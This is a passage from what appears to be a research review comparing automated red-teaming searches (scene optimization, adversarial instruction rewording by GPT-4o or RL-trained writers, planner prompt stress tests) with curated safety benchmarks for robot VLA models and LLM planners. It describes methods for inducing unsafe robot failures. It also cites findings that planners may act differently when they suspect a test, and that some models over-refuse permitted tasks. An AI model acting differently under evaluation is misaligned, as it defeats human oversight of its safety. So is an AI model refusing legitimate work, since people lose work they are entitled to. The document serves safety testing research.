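The headline rates appear to be per search, not per rollout, and each search had up to ten rollouts. When the team reran the optimized scenes on the model they had optimized them for, a single run produced a violation 46% to 71% of the time, and a set of five runs produced at least one violation 64% to 89% of the time.

With the hazard where the annotators had placed it, the rates were already 38.7% to 57.0% for one run and 49.0% to 82.6% for five. Optimization raised them by an average of 10.3 and 12.1 percentage points, respectively. Most of the effect therefore came from the annotators' placement, which they had chosen knowing where the gripper would go and had tested on a VLA model. Starting the hazard at a random position gave clearly worse results, while a random orientation made little difference.

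Repetition alone can also find violations. If a scene causes a violation half the time, running it ten times without moving anything produces at least one violation 99.9% of the time. A fair test of the optimizer would compare ten rollouts in which it moves the hazard with ten in which the hazard stays in place. The five-run figures come close to this comparison and suggest that moving the hazard has a modest benefit. The benefit may be larger in scenes where the original placement rarely caused a violation.

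The study also has no baseline that places hazards at random and uses the same number of rollouts without refining them. It shows that VLA models will readily grip a knife or hit a bottle placed in their way, but not how much faster a search finds such scenes than random testing does, or how often they would occur in a home.

The researchers then ran π0 and π0.5 on real Franka arms. Both models succeeded at three simple tasks, such as putting a carrot on a bowl, more than 90% of the time. When a knife lay on the target object or cups stood along the arm's path, the robots gripped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials (ten per task). The researchers chose those positions themselves, so the trials confirm that the hazards also occur on real robots but do not test the refinement step.

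Zhang and colleagues also used unsafe runs to help prevent violations. They collected 400 unsafe and 400 safe rollouts and trained a small monitor on some of them. The monitor uses π0's internal activity to stop the robot before a violation. It cut the violation rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks included in its training, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two unseen tasks. It also stopped some harmless runs, which reduced normal task success by 4 and 10 percentage points.

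### Whether the robot could still have finished the task

RedVLA is meant to leave every task possible, so that a careful robot could finish it safely. In one group of three scenes, a robot should light a stove and put a moka pot on it, with a hazard such as a mug nearby. Six models each tried every scene ten times, and all 180 attempts failed to finish the task. In another group, which has five scenes with fire and electrical hazards, no model finished more than two scenes in any round.

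Zhang and colleagues attribute the zero to the models turning to the hazard instead of the pot. This is plausible, since five of the six models put the wrong object on the lit stove in at least 80% of attempts. But these failures don't show that the task was possible. The annotators and a reviewer checked only that a collision-free path existed in theory, and nobody had to carry out the task.

Some details of the method count against the general claim. The list of hazards includes objects placed at the destination "to obstruct task completion" and scenes where the target moves progressively out of the robot's reach. In the published example, a book takes the place of the moka pot. The annotators judged the task possible because the robot could avoid the book or turn off the stove. Turning off the stove would prevent a fire but would contradict the instruction, which was to turn it on.

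Q-DEG's rule would have given scenes without a success a score of zero. That would be too strict for a safety test, because a robot that can't reach the pot should still stop rather than put a book on a lit stove. Feasibility matters more with collisions. If a bottle blocks every route to the bowl, a collision shows that the robot failed to stop, but if there was a clear route, it shows that the robot chose a bad one, which an engineer would fix differently. A person could check for a clear route by guiding the arm through each task once by remote control.

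### Random tests for unsafe behaviour

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their methods with random testing on an equal budget, which RedVLA does not do, though they ran a different kind of test. They injected faults into six simulated tasks, for example by hiding part of the scene's information, swapping two objects in the instruction, delaying one arm or releasing an object too early. They tested two robot policies, one of which, RDT, is a VLA model. None of the methods used the results of earlier tests to guide later ones.

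Each method had 600 tests. The team's own generator, designed to cover as many combinations of task, policy and fault as possible, produced safety violations in 35.3% of its valid tests. Random testing, which drew from the same set of valid faults, produced them in 36.1%. The generator covered all 74 combinations in every repetition, while random testing covered only 59 to 63. Even so, random testing found 39 distinct failure patterns and the generator found 27. A third method, which always applied the first suitable fault, had the highest violation rate, 41.3%, but found only 8 patterns.

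The simulator's ordinary random variations produced no violations in 600 tests. Part of the contrast with the injected-fault tests may come from how Tian and colleagues defined their measures, because the runs without injected faults registered no safety challenges. Some injected faults also reveal less about the robot than others. Releasing an object early led to a violation in all 200 trials, but the test itself caused the early release.

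Even so, the choice of what to vary mattered more than the choice of method. The same was true in RedVLA, where adding a hazard to ordinary scenes raised π0's violation rate from 0.5% to 93.2%, while moving the hazard closer added about 10 percentage points on average. In a safety test of a household robot, deciding to put a knife on the counter probably matters more than whether its position is chosen by CMA-ES or at random.

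### Signal temporal logic has not yet guided such a search

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a full falsification search, guided by the robustness score of an STL rule, on a VLA model or a robot driven by a language model. Some studies have done parts of this. Fan and colleagues computed STL scores for VLA rollouts but kept the scenes fixed. *STeP* (2026) computes these scores while a robot is working, so that the robot can change its plan when it is about to break a requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a language model to search for failures in conventional controllers.

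The scene experiments provide some of the evidence that such a study would. Q-DEG shows that CMA-ES can make progress over 25 scene parameters even when the model's behaviour varies between runs and each score is based on four rollouts. RedVLA shows that distance to a hazard can guide a search towards violations on six models. FATE-VLA shows that a surrogate can find a usable pattern even in pass/fail results.

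These experiments are no substitute for a search guided by a rule with several timed parts, such as a limit on the blade's speed whenever a hand is near. The parts of such a rule can have different units, and one part can hide another, problems that none of these experiments had to solve. They also provide little evidence about rare dangers. RedVLA started from scenes in which a person had already made a model misbehave, and GR00T failed its task in a third of random scenes. The closest case was π0.5, which failed 2% of its standard tasks, but that figure counts task failures, not unsafe behaviour.

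A first direct comparison of guided search and random sampling would need few new tools. Fan and colleagues' rules already score every rollout, and a score is all CMA-ES needs to guide its search. A tester could use CMA-ES to vary the objects' positions over a few hundred rollouts, sample positions at random from the same range for the same number of rollouts, and rerun every violation with new seeds. The rule would have to be one that current models seldom break, because otherwise random sampling would find violations too easily for guided search to show an advantage.

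## Experiments that search over instructions and planner inputs

CMA-ES can move a bowl left 2 centimetres at a time and check the score after each move, but it can't change a sentence gradually like this because nothing lies halfway between "open the drawer" and "pull the handle towards you".

Positions also make it easy to keep the task the same. In Q-DEG, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the size of the solver's correction from the score of any scene that had contradicted the instruction. Instructions have no equally natural measure of distance. Counting changed letters doesn't work, since "put the bowl on the drawer" and "put the bowl in the drawer" differ by one letter but are different tasks, while "turn off the LED" and "suppress its glow" share no words but can mean the same thing. Researchers often compare embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns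 to sentences so that similar sentences get similar numbers. Embeddings handle synonyms better, but two instructions that differ only in "left" and "right" can still have similar embeddings.

A reworded instruction must also be something a user would plausibly say. If a robot fails when told to "elevate the cylindrical beverage vessel", its developer learns little about how it will behave in a kitchen.

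Wording matters this much partly because robots are trained on instructions with little variety. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in current VLA training datasets are unique. Zhan, Chen and colleagues add in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* that strong visual cues can overwhelm the instruction, causing a model to overfit to particular phrasings and ignore their meaning.

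### A language model proposes, the robot's failures feed back

The usual way round the missing distance is to let a language model write the candidates. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, were early to try this on robots. Their method, ERT, looks for a set of instructions $c_1, \dots, c_N$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, c_i) - \text{Div}(\{c_1, \dots, c_N\}),$$

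where $R(\pi, c_i)$ is the success of robot model $\pi$ on instruction $c_i$ and Div measures how varied the set is. Every instruction must describe a task that the robot can do in the scene.

GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and a short task label such as "turn_off_light". It writes five sets of instructions, and the program keeps the set whose embeddings differ most. The robot tries each instruction, and the ones it fails to carry out go into GPT-4o's next prompt as examples to imitate. The feedback is pass or fail, so it doesn't show how close each wording came to causing a failure.

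The first robot model they tested, 3D-Diffuser, is much smaller than a typical VLA model. On the 27 tasks of the CALVIN benchmark, it succeeded 90% of the time with the benchmark's own instructions and 53% with ERT's. When GPT-4o just rephrased the benchmark's instructions, the success rate was 66.9%, so more than half of the drop occurred without any search.

The drops were larger in other tests. On the RLBench benchmark, 3D-Diffuser's success rate fell from 79% to 3%. On the task of picking up a Coke can, OpenVLA's fell from 76% to 30.8%. These results show that the models depend heavily on wording, which a fixed benchmark with one instruction for the Coke can will miss. They do not show whether feedback helps, because both come from ERT's first round, before any failures had been fed back. The evidence for feedback comes from CALVIN, where later rounds lowered success further. Instructions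 refined against 3D-Diffuser also reduced the success of a second model, GR-1, so the search had found more than the quirks of one model.

Karnik and colleagues relied largely on GPT-4o to preserve the meaning of the instructions. They prompted it to describe the task correctly and report no separate check. At least one instruction did not match its task. For a task that required pushing an object into a drawer, GPT-4o wrote "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully." The robot succeeded 7.29% of the time, but even a robot that followed the instruction perfectly would have failed, because success required the object to go into the drawer.

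All of these figures count task failure. Karnik and colleagues used separate prompts for unsafe behaviour, which they defined as making objects fall off the table. They show four example runs but do not give a rate. In one run, the instruction was "Rotate the blue object 10 degrees clockwise, keeping it in place", and objects still ended up on the floor, so a harmless instruction can lead to an unsafe run.

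### Searching by style

ERT can keep finding the same kind of failure. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Q-DIG, a quality-diversity search. Q-DIG's map has eight cells, one for each style of wording. GPT-4o rewrites instructions towards a chosen style, and the search keeps the best instruction in each cell. Five of the styles come from Karnik and colleagues, who analysed failures and identified step-by-step instructions, rare words, a human point of view, adverbs and unnecessary actions.

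Q-DIG scores each instruction by the variance of its outcome, so the best instruction is not the one that fails most often. The published scores for one task, which include 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, fit the formula $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate over ten rollouts per instruction. An instruction that fails half the time scores 1, and one that always fails scores 0. As in Q-DEG, requiring an occasional success removes many impossible requests.

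Passing the filter does not guarantee that a new instruction still asks for the original task. If a VLA model mostly ignores the words, as Zhan and colleagues describe, it may do the usual task even when the new instruction asks for something else. The checker would then record a success, and the faulty instruction would pass.

Srikanth and colleagues compared Q-DIG with ERT and with plain rephrasing on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. For each task, they held out two of the ten instructions each method produced and ran each one 50 times. The table gives the success rates of the models before any retraining.

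| Instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| Plain rephrasing | 90.3% | 90.7% | 28.2% |
| ERT | 66.2% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Q-DIG | 63.9% | 67.5% | 33.7% |

On the two stronger models, plain rephrasing lowered performance by 6 or 7 percentage points, while the two guided methods lowered it by about 30. GR00T was so sensitive that plain rephrasing hurt its performance more than Q-DIG did. Similarly, random scenes had hurt π0-FAST more than Q-DEG's scenes had.

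However, the guided methods used far more rollouts to choose their instructions. ERT and Q-DIG each ran the same number of rounds, six on LIBERO for most models. With ten instructions per round and ten rollouts per instruction, six rounds took 600 rollouts per task. Plain rephrasing used none to choose its instructions. A fairer baseline would generate 60 plain rephrasings, run each ten times and keep the ten worst. This would show how much of the 30-point drop comes from learning from failures and how much from testing more candidates. GPT-4o also saw a picture of the scene in ERT and Q-DIG, which could make its instructions harder even without feedback.

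Q-DIG found more kinds of wording by its own measure, filling 97% of the style cells on LIBERO, compared with 36% for plain rephrasing and 33% for ERT. But Q-DIG's prompts named those styles, and GPT-4o both wrote the instructions and sorted them into styles. On BLEU diversity, a standard measure of how much texts differ, the three methods scored nearly the same, with Q-DIG slightly lowest.

Forty people judged a sample of the instructions, which is more human checking than ERT had. On average, they ranked Q-DIG's instructions as the most human-like. On a seven-point scale, they rated Q-DIG's clearly higher than ERT's but not significantly higher than those produced by plain rephrasing. They were asked whether a person might say each instruction, but not whether it still described the same task, so an instruction they judged natural could still have asked for the wrong object, such as a different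 drawer.

Unlike the Q-DEG team, Srikanth and colleagues also ran cases from their search on hardware. They gave four Q-DIG instructions to a Kinova arm that had to push a Coke can. The arm succeeded in nine of ten trials with the original wording. With the new wordings it succeeded in 0, 8, 5 and 10 of ten trials, compared with 4, 7, 4 and 10 in simulation. The ordering is similar, although ten trials are too few to separate 0 from 4 with much confidence.

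The retraining results weaken the case for the more elaborate search. The team retrained each model on the instructions from each method and averaged its success over original and held-out instructions. For π0.5, all three methods raised the average from 76.8% to between 82.3% and 82.6%, so rephrasing, which needs no search rollouts, was about as useful as searching. For OpenVLA-OFT, ERT's instructions did best, with 87.3% against 82.1% for Q-DIG's, and rephrasing made the model worse. For GR00T, Q-DIG's instructions did best. Developers who want training data could reasonably try rephrasing first and search only where it fails.

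### Training a model to find the wording

ERT and Q-DIG change GPT-4o's prompt but don't train the model. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAERT, which uses reinforcement learning to train the instruction writer, rewarding it when the robot fails in simulation. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make the writer repeat a few successful wordings. DAERT builds on estimates of how well a writer choosing uniformly at random would do, which is meant to keep many promising wordings in use.

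Across π0 and OpenVLA, average success fell from 93.33% to 5.85%. This is the most striking of the three results and the hardest to interpret, because the model that writes the instructions is rewarded for a failed rollout whether the wording was difficult or the task had changed. Training on failures can therefore push it towards instructions that ask for a different task. The abstract doesn't specify who checked that the instructions kept their original meaning. With success this low, that check matters more than the optimizer. People could estimate how many of the failures occurred on the original task by reading a random sample of 200 instructions without knowing which had failed.

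*SABER* limits how far the instruction drifts from the original by giving its trained attacker a budget of small edits. A small budget keeps the text similar, but an edit can still change the meaning, for example by turning "on" into "in". *SABER* is one of the few instruction searches to count constraint violations as well as task failures. Violations are closer to unsafe behaviour, and they rose by 33% in its experiments on six VLA models.

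### Stress-testing LLM planners

Besides the user's instruction, an LLM planner's prompt may contain object positions, speeds, examples of good decisions and general advice on how to behave. Any of these can be missing or wrong. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) searched over these inputs with a version of adaptive stress testing, the method researchers had used to test aircraft collision warnings.

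The main test is a simulated highway. At each step, the planner reads a description of the nearby cars and chooses to merge left or right, accelerate, slow down or make no change. The search freezes the traffic at one moment and changes only the prompt. It can remove any of four kinds of sensor reading (position, speed, acceleration and lane), add noise, shuffle the details, remove the worked examples, and set the general advice to "conservative" or "aggressive".

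Simple rules assemble each prompt, so nobody has to check hundreds of free rewordings. Shuffling the details doesn't change their meaning, and omitting a speed reading simulates a broken sensor. But when the advice changes from conservative to aggressive, a planner that drives faster is following its instructions. Unlike ordinary adaptive stress testing, the search has no term for how likely each fault is, so it penalises losing three sensors at once no more than shuffling the text.

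Each prompt keeps at least one sensor, which allows 15 sensor combinations. The other four choices have two settings each, so there are 240 possible prompts. A tree search builds a prompt one change at a time. After each change, it collects several decisions from the planner (five in the team's cost example). The reward is the rise in "undesirability" since the previous prompt.

The team tried three definitions of undesirability. Two of them measure the planner's uncertainty by how much its repeated decisions differ. One is the entropy of the decisions, which for five possible actions is

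$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_a p_a \ln p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of samples in which the planner chose action $a$. It is 0 when all the decisions agree and 1 when they are spread evenly over the five actions.

A planner's uncertainty is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead and the planner is run five times on each of two prompts. On the first, it chooses to slow down three times and to merge into an empty lane twice, so $H$ is about 0.42, though either choice may be safe. On the second, it chooses to accelerate all five times, so $H$ is 0 and the car hits the lorry. A search rewarded for uncertainty would favour the first prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues count both inconsistent decisions and consistent decisions that end in a crash as failures, but only their third definition targets the consistent ones.

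That definition is the negative of the simulator's reward, averaged over the sampled decisions. The simulator rewards driving fast without colliding, so the score rises when the car crashes and, by less, when it slows down. A search could therefore raise the score somewhat by making the planner drive more slowly. In tests on ten new drives with Qwen, one of the models, prompts based on this score led to some crashes, but the team found it hard to cause them consistently. The team suggests that the new traffic may have differed too much from the 20 frozen scenes used to create the prompts.

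### Whether the tree search beat chance

Chakraborty and colleagues did not run a random baseline, but their results allow a rough comparison with one. They searched nearly the whole space of 240 prompts, then repeated the search with only about 60. A random quarter of the space would be expected to have the same share as the whole space of prompts that made the planner uncertain, so the smaller search should have found a higher share if the guidance worked.

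In the full searches, the planner gave more than two different decisions on 45% or 46% of the prompts, depending on which uncertainty measure guided the search. In the smaller searches, it did so on 43% to 47%. Chakraborty and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that a partial search characterizes a planner efficiently, which is fair if the aim is an overall picture from fewer prompts. But the tree search was only about as good at finding bad prompts as random selection would have been.

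The models were uncertain so often that little else happened. Llama, the smallest, was uncertain on about 60% of prompts, and even Qwen, the steadiest, was uncertain on about 24%. The search space is also small enough to test completely. Testing 20 scenes, with 240 prompts each and five decisions per prompt, takes 24,000 model calls, which the team estimates would cost more than $100. Guided search is more useful when prompts can contain dozens of objects or noise can take any value. All four models were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the much stronger planners available in late 2026.

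The tester could use a better reward for safety here, because the simulator tracks the position of every car. The tester could carry out each decision for a few seconds and record the smallest gap to another car. For the rule "the gap stays above 10 metres", the robustness score is that gap minus 10. This score would fall as the lorry came closer, even if all five decisions agreed. The tester could also give 240 random prompts and 240 guided ones the same number of model calls. The same approach would work for a kitchen planner if a simulator can execute its plan.

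### Planners that suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models often suspect they are being evaluated. Unlike a gearbox, a planner built on such a model may therefore behave differently in a test than in someone's home.

A search can produce contrived cases, such as a prompt with three missing sensors, or a counter with a knife, a bottle of bleach and a toddler's hand in a row. If the planner is more careful because the scene looks like a test, the search will miss failures that occur in use. The planner could also treat the scene as a puzzle in which nobody can get hurt, and take a risk it would otherwise avoid. Rerunning the counterexample with new random seeds won't reveal either error, since the scene looks just as contrived. A tester can get some idea of the size of the problem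 by rebuilding the same hazard inside recorded scenes from real kitchens, with the clutter and half-finished instructions left in, and comparing the planner's choices.

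## What curated benchmarks find, and at what cost

Early versions of the curated benchmark in *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) ran into the same problem. They put the planner straight in front of a hazard, and it often treated the situation as a possible test. Alt therefore gave the robot one or two ordinary chores first and worded each instruction the way a busy colleague or relative might. In one task, the operator wants a chopping board cleared and tells the robot to move the knife as well, but the only free space is a child's toy box.

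A search for small distances between blade and hand would never flag the knife in the box, because no hand is near it. A person had to anticipate that a child might open the box later.

### Hazards that people wrote down

Sinha and colleagues give more examples: serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A robot can do all three slowly and gently without touching anyone. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every such constraint, but a benchmark needs only a sample of them.

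Some of these hazards, unlike the peanuts, have a geometric quantity that gives a usable score once a person has named the hazard. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests a humanoid's planner against five threshold rules and leaves "do not hand the tool blade-first" to future work. Distance can't express that rule, but the angle between the blade and the receiving hand could.

Benchmarks differ in where they place the danger. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) places it in the instruction itself, such as a request to microwave eggs. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places it in the order of steps. If a robot puts an apple on a stained plate and wipes up afterwards, the final scene looks fine, so the benchmark's program checks for stains before the apple goes down. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025)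 presents ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that starts from hospital injury reports, including one about a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in their mouth. In RoboRisk, the benchmark introduced in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions a pear allergy and asks for a pear in the next round. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the planner choose between going ahead, refusing, asking a question, adding safeguards, recovering from a mistake and calling a person.

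| Benchmark | Size | Who wrote the cases | How runs are judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 450 hazardous and 300 safe tasks | GPT-4 drafted, people reviewed | simulator state, and GPT-4 reading the plan | the best of nine planner designs refused 10% of detailed hazardous tasks |
| IS-Bench | 161 scenarios, 388 risks | GPT-4o drafted, people filtered | simulator state before or after each risky step | every model finished fewer than 40% of tasks safely |
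| ASIMOV-2.0 | 319 texts, 287 videos, 164 images | Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted from injury reports and robot limits | labels from human raters | three top models named the likely injury in 92% of texts on average |
| RoboRisk | 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks | the team, with scenes built by a coding agent | people check every run | four planners caused or risked harm in 9% to 61% of simulated runs |
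| SayDo | 11 tasks, each in six settings | Alt, partly from earlier studies | simulator state, or a model for text answers | unsafe actions in 14% of chats and 47% of runs on a simulated arm |
| EmbodiSafety | 1,632 decisions | GPT-5.6 drafted, five experts reviewed | a model with reference answers | the best model got 56% of single images and 62% of sequences fully right |

The first three results come from models from 2025 or earlier and are poor guides to current planners. The other three date from November 2026. ASIMOV also has a newer part, ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada announced in July 2026. It tests whether a planner refuses unsafe calls to a VLA model, recognises an impossible task and asks for human help when unsure.

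The planners tested in RoboRisk did worst on tasks where nobody was in the way. In one group of these tasks, the robot has to carry a drink past something that must stay dry, such as a laptop, and in another it has to put down a hot tool near fabric or paper. The published figures imply that GPT-6 Astra caused or risked harm in 17 of 27 runs of these tasks, compared with 3 of 36 runs in which it had to move a sharp or heavy object around a person's arm or give one to someone. An optimizer could vary the laptop's position, since its distance from the cup can be measured, but only because the team had already thought of the spill.

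In 73% of the unsafe episodes in SayDo, the models flagged the danger before acting and then acted anyway, so ignorance of the hazard does not explain most of the failures.

Benchmarks can also detect excessive caution, which a search for violations will always miss. On EmbodiSafety, Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a harmful goal, but it held back in 49% of the single-image cases where it should have gone ahead.

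### Changing the conditions by hand

People can also vary a scene without an optimizer. Many VLA models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO's standard tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven aspects of those tasks, including the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and changes to the camera angle and starting pose were among the most damaging. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) alters the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and models that had scored above 90% dropped to 0% in some of its settings. *LIBERO-X* (2026) combines changes in levels of increasing difficulty, and success falls as the changes accumulate.

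Those drops are at least as large as the drop from 98% to 38% that Q-DEG's scenes caused in π0.5. The comparison is loose because nobody has controlled for how far each set of scenes departs from the ordinary ones. Even so, a tester can move the camera to find out whether a VLA model is fragile. All three benchmarks count task failure, not unsafe behaviour.

### What a fixed set makes possible

SayDo's main result depends on every model facing the same cases. Alt wrote each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to direct control of a simulated arm, and gave the same information about the hazard in each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 2% of the chats and 80% of the simulator runs. The rate rose by 65 percentage points across the three open-weight models, but the three closed models showed no measurable rise (95% interval −13 to +8 points). If Alt had searched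 separately for scenes that were hard for each model, the six models would have faced different scenes, and Alt could not have attributed the differences to the setting.

A fixed set of tasks also lets researchers test a system before and after a repair. Zhu and colleagues gave their planners a list of safety rules and added a guard, LEASH, in which a second model checks the task, each action and certain irreversible steps. On the same 92 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's harmful runs fell from 31 of 276 to none.

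Later teams can reuse a curated benchmark without repeating the design work. *EMBGuard* (2026) uses 59 IS-Bench tasks to test a different guard, and *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses 269 hazardous tasks from SafeAgentBench to test agents that learn from their own experience. Fan and colleagues kept the original benchmarks' protocols when they added their safety scores, so the success rates can still be compared with the public leaderboards.

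Lu and colleagues also had people carry out a safe solution to every IS-Bench task in the simulator, so a robot's failure can't be blamed on the task being impossible. It is still unclear whether some of RedVLA's scenes have a safe solution.

Reusing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that two scores are comparable, though. Yin and colleagues found that the LLM-Planner design, running on GPT-4, refused none of SafeAgentBench's detailed hazardous tasks. *SafeMind* (2025) reports that the same design refused 37% of them on GPT-4o, but that refusals of abstractly worded hazards fell from 31% to 13%. The newer model may account for both changes, or the two teams may have set up the planner differently.

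### How a benchmark wears out

The clearest case of saturation comes from office software. Styles and Miller (2026) report in *WorkBench Revisited* that the best agent completed 43% of a benchmark's tasks in March 2024 and 98% in June 2026. Harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%, or about 13 of 690. If the next agent causes harm in 7 tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

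Parts of the robot benchmarks are close to that point. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, already reports that two models of that time scored about 90% on its injury questions. Jindal and colleagues set harder tasks, which left more room for improvement. Models that could name the likely injury were worse at judging how a proposed action would affect it, and the top score on that task was 74%. When asked to point at objects that a particular robot could safely handle, every model broke the stated limits in more than a third of cases.

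Developers can also raise a score by training on data that resembles the test. *LIBERO-PRO* attributes the high scores on LIBERO largely to memorised movements and layouts. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples made for EmbodiSafety. The smaller model's share of fully correct decisions on single images rose from 21% to 45%. On sequences, however, it held back in 72% of the cases where it should have gone ahead, up from 11%, a change that the headline score alone would not have shown.

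RoboRisk has a subtler version of the problem, because the same team wrote the tasks and the 13 safety rules that accompany the guard. One rule forbids carrying open liquid containers over objects that must stay dry, which nearly describes the laptop task. Planners in the baseline runs received no rules. The fall from 31 harmful runs to none is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can follow a written rule with a guard in place, but much weaker evidence about hazards the rules don't cover.

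Curated benchmarks also leave cases out. Lu and colleagues removed risks that were exceedingly rare or hard to simulate. Jindal and colleagues dropped scenarios on which their raters disagreed, so the benchmark contains few of the judgement calls that a household robot will have to make. Fan and colleagues used scenes without people, and their rules don't yet cover heat or actual spills. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that benchmarks for embodied agents are concentrated in household simulators, and according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), none yet measures whether real robots do what real users want over repeated sessions.

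Search can fill only some of these gaps. Alt kept the objects in fixed positions. An optimizer could easily move the toy box, but it could not generate the pear allergy.

### What one distinct failure costs

To compare the two methods on cost, a tester can divide everything spent by the number of different problems found:

$$\text{cost per failure} = \frac{L + n\,c + R}{D}$$

Here $L$ is the cost of set-up labour, $n$ the number of rollouts, $c$ the cost of one rollout, $R$ the cost of human review, and $D$ the number of distinct unsafe failures that remain after review.

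Zhu and colleagues provide a figure for $c$. With two GPT planners, a guarded RoboRisk run cost about $0.79 at official prices and took about four minutes. The table below also uses their benchmark size of 92 tasks with three runs each. Every other number in it is an assumption, including labour at $60 an hour.

| | Curated benchmark | Falsification search |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up, paid once | 92 tasks at 5 hours each: $27,600 | 5 rules with adjustable scenes at 25 hours each: $7,500 |
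| Rollouts per model, at $0.80 | 276: $220 | 2,000, including reruns: $1,600 |
| Labour per model | 5 minutes' review of every run: $1,380 | 5 minutes' review of 100 flagged runs, 10 hours' retuning: $1,100 |
| Distinct failures per model | 8 | 5 |
| **Cost per failure, one model** | **$3,650** | **$2,040** |
| **Cost per failure, ten models** | **$545** | **$690** |

Search is cheaper for a single model because five adjustable scenes take less work to design than 92 fixed ones. The benchmark costs more to set up but less for each further model, so on these assumptions it becomes cheaper from the sixth model on. A team that downloads an existing benchmark avoids the set-up cost and pays about $200 per failure from the first model. This is a strong reason to run a published benchmark before building a search, if one fits the robot.

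Having a language model draft the cases reduces the set-up work but doesn't eliminate it. After GPT-5.6 had screened EmbodiSafety's cases, experts still revised or removed 8% of them. Review is also hard to automate. Zhu and colleagues wrote a checking program for each simulated task but had people decide every label, because they couldn't define every possible hazard in advance.

The ranking is sensitive to $D$. If developers fix the problems the benchmark covers and it finds one failure per model instead of eight, each failure costs $4,360 over ten models, and search is far cheaper if it still finds five. But if those five turn out to be one fault seen from five positions, search's cost per failure over ten models rises from $690 to $3,450. The price of a rollout matters less, although halving it would make the two methods about equal at ten models. Search also takes longer, since its 2,000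 rollouts occupy one simulator for more than five days, while the benchmark's 276 take about 19 hours.

### What the published comparisons compare

No published experiment appears to have compared how many distinct unsafe failures a guided search and a curated safety benchmark find on the same budget. The falsification competition, FATE-VLA and Q-DEG all used random testing as the equal-budget baseline. Tian and colleagues counted safety violations at equal budgets but did not include a guided method, and RedVLA had no equal-budget baseline. Srikanth and colleagues came closest by comparing Q-DIG's wordings with the benchmark's own, but not at equal budget.

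The claim that search finds unsafe robot behaviour more efficiently than a curated benchmark is therefore untested. A fair test would have to limit people's time as well as rollouts, because a benchmark's advantage comes from the thought put into its cases. Two teams could each get 100 hours and 1,000 rollouts on the same robot, one to write cases and the other to build and run a search. Reviewers who didn't know which team found each failure would then group the failures into distinct problems.

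### Turning counterexamples into the next benchmark

Developers can use both methods. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes using ASIMOV-2.0 together with automated red-teaming that looks for new weaknesses. Developers can also add each confirmed counterexample to the fixed set. On the assumptions above, finding five failures in one model costs about $10,200, while replaying those five scenes ten times each on the next model costs $40 plus review. The scenes will probably be of some use there, because the instructions that Karnik and colleagues refined against one robot model also made a second succeed less often.

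A search selects scenes that are hard for one particular model, which biases comparisons between that model and others. Suppose a search on model A yields 50 scenes that A fails, and model B fails only 20 of them. B isn't necessarily safer, because a search on B might have yielded 50 scenes that B fails and A mostly passes. To compare the two fairly, a tester can pool equal numbers of scenes from searches on both, or use the scenes to compare only models that had no part in the search. It also helps to report the found scenes separately from the hand-written ones, because otherwise the overall failure rate will jump whenever a search finds many failures, even if the robot hasn't changed.

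Counterexamples, like any other test cases, become less useful as tests once developers train on them. Zhao and colleagues held back a fifth of their scenes from retraining for this reason, and a benchmark's maintainers could similarly keep part of each new batch hidden from developers.

A search can also start from benchmark cases. Zhu and colleagues expanded 19 base tasks to 92 by keeping the layout and swapping the objects, replacing water with coffee and the laptop with a keyboard. They did not vary the laptop's position. Most of the set-up work for a search over positions is already done, because the hazard has been written down and the simulator built.

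## Judging safety in open-ended tasks

Every search described so far began with a rule that somebody had already written. The instruction "tidy the kitchen" doesn't come with a rule, and it doesn't mention knives, burners or tablets. A tester therefore has to think of what could go wrong and write a rule against it before an optimizer can search for violations. The search then finds only violations of that rule.

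How hard the rule is to write depends on the hazard. The limits in this table are invented.

| Hazard while tidying | What the checker has to know | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| The arm presses against someone | contact force | the force never exceeds 50 newtons |
| A knife passes close to a hand | distance from blade to hand | the distance never falls below 10 centimetres |
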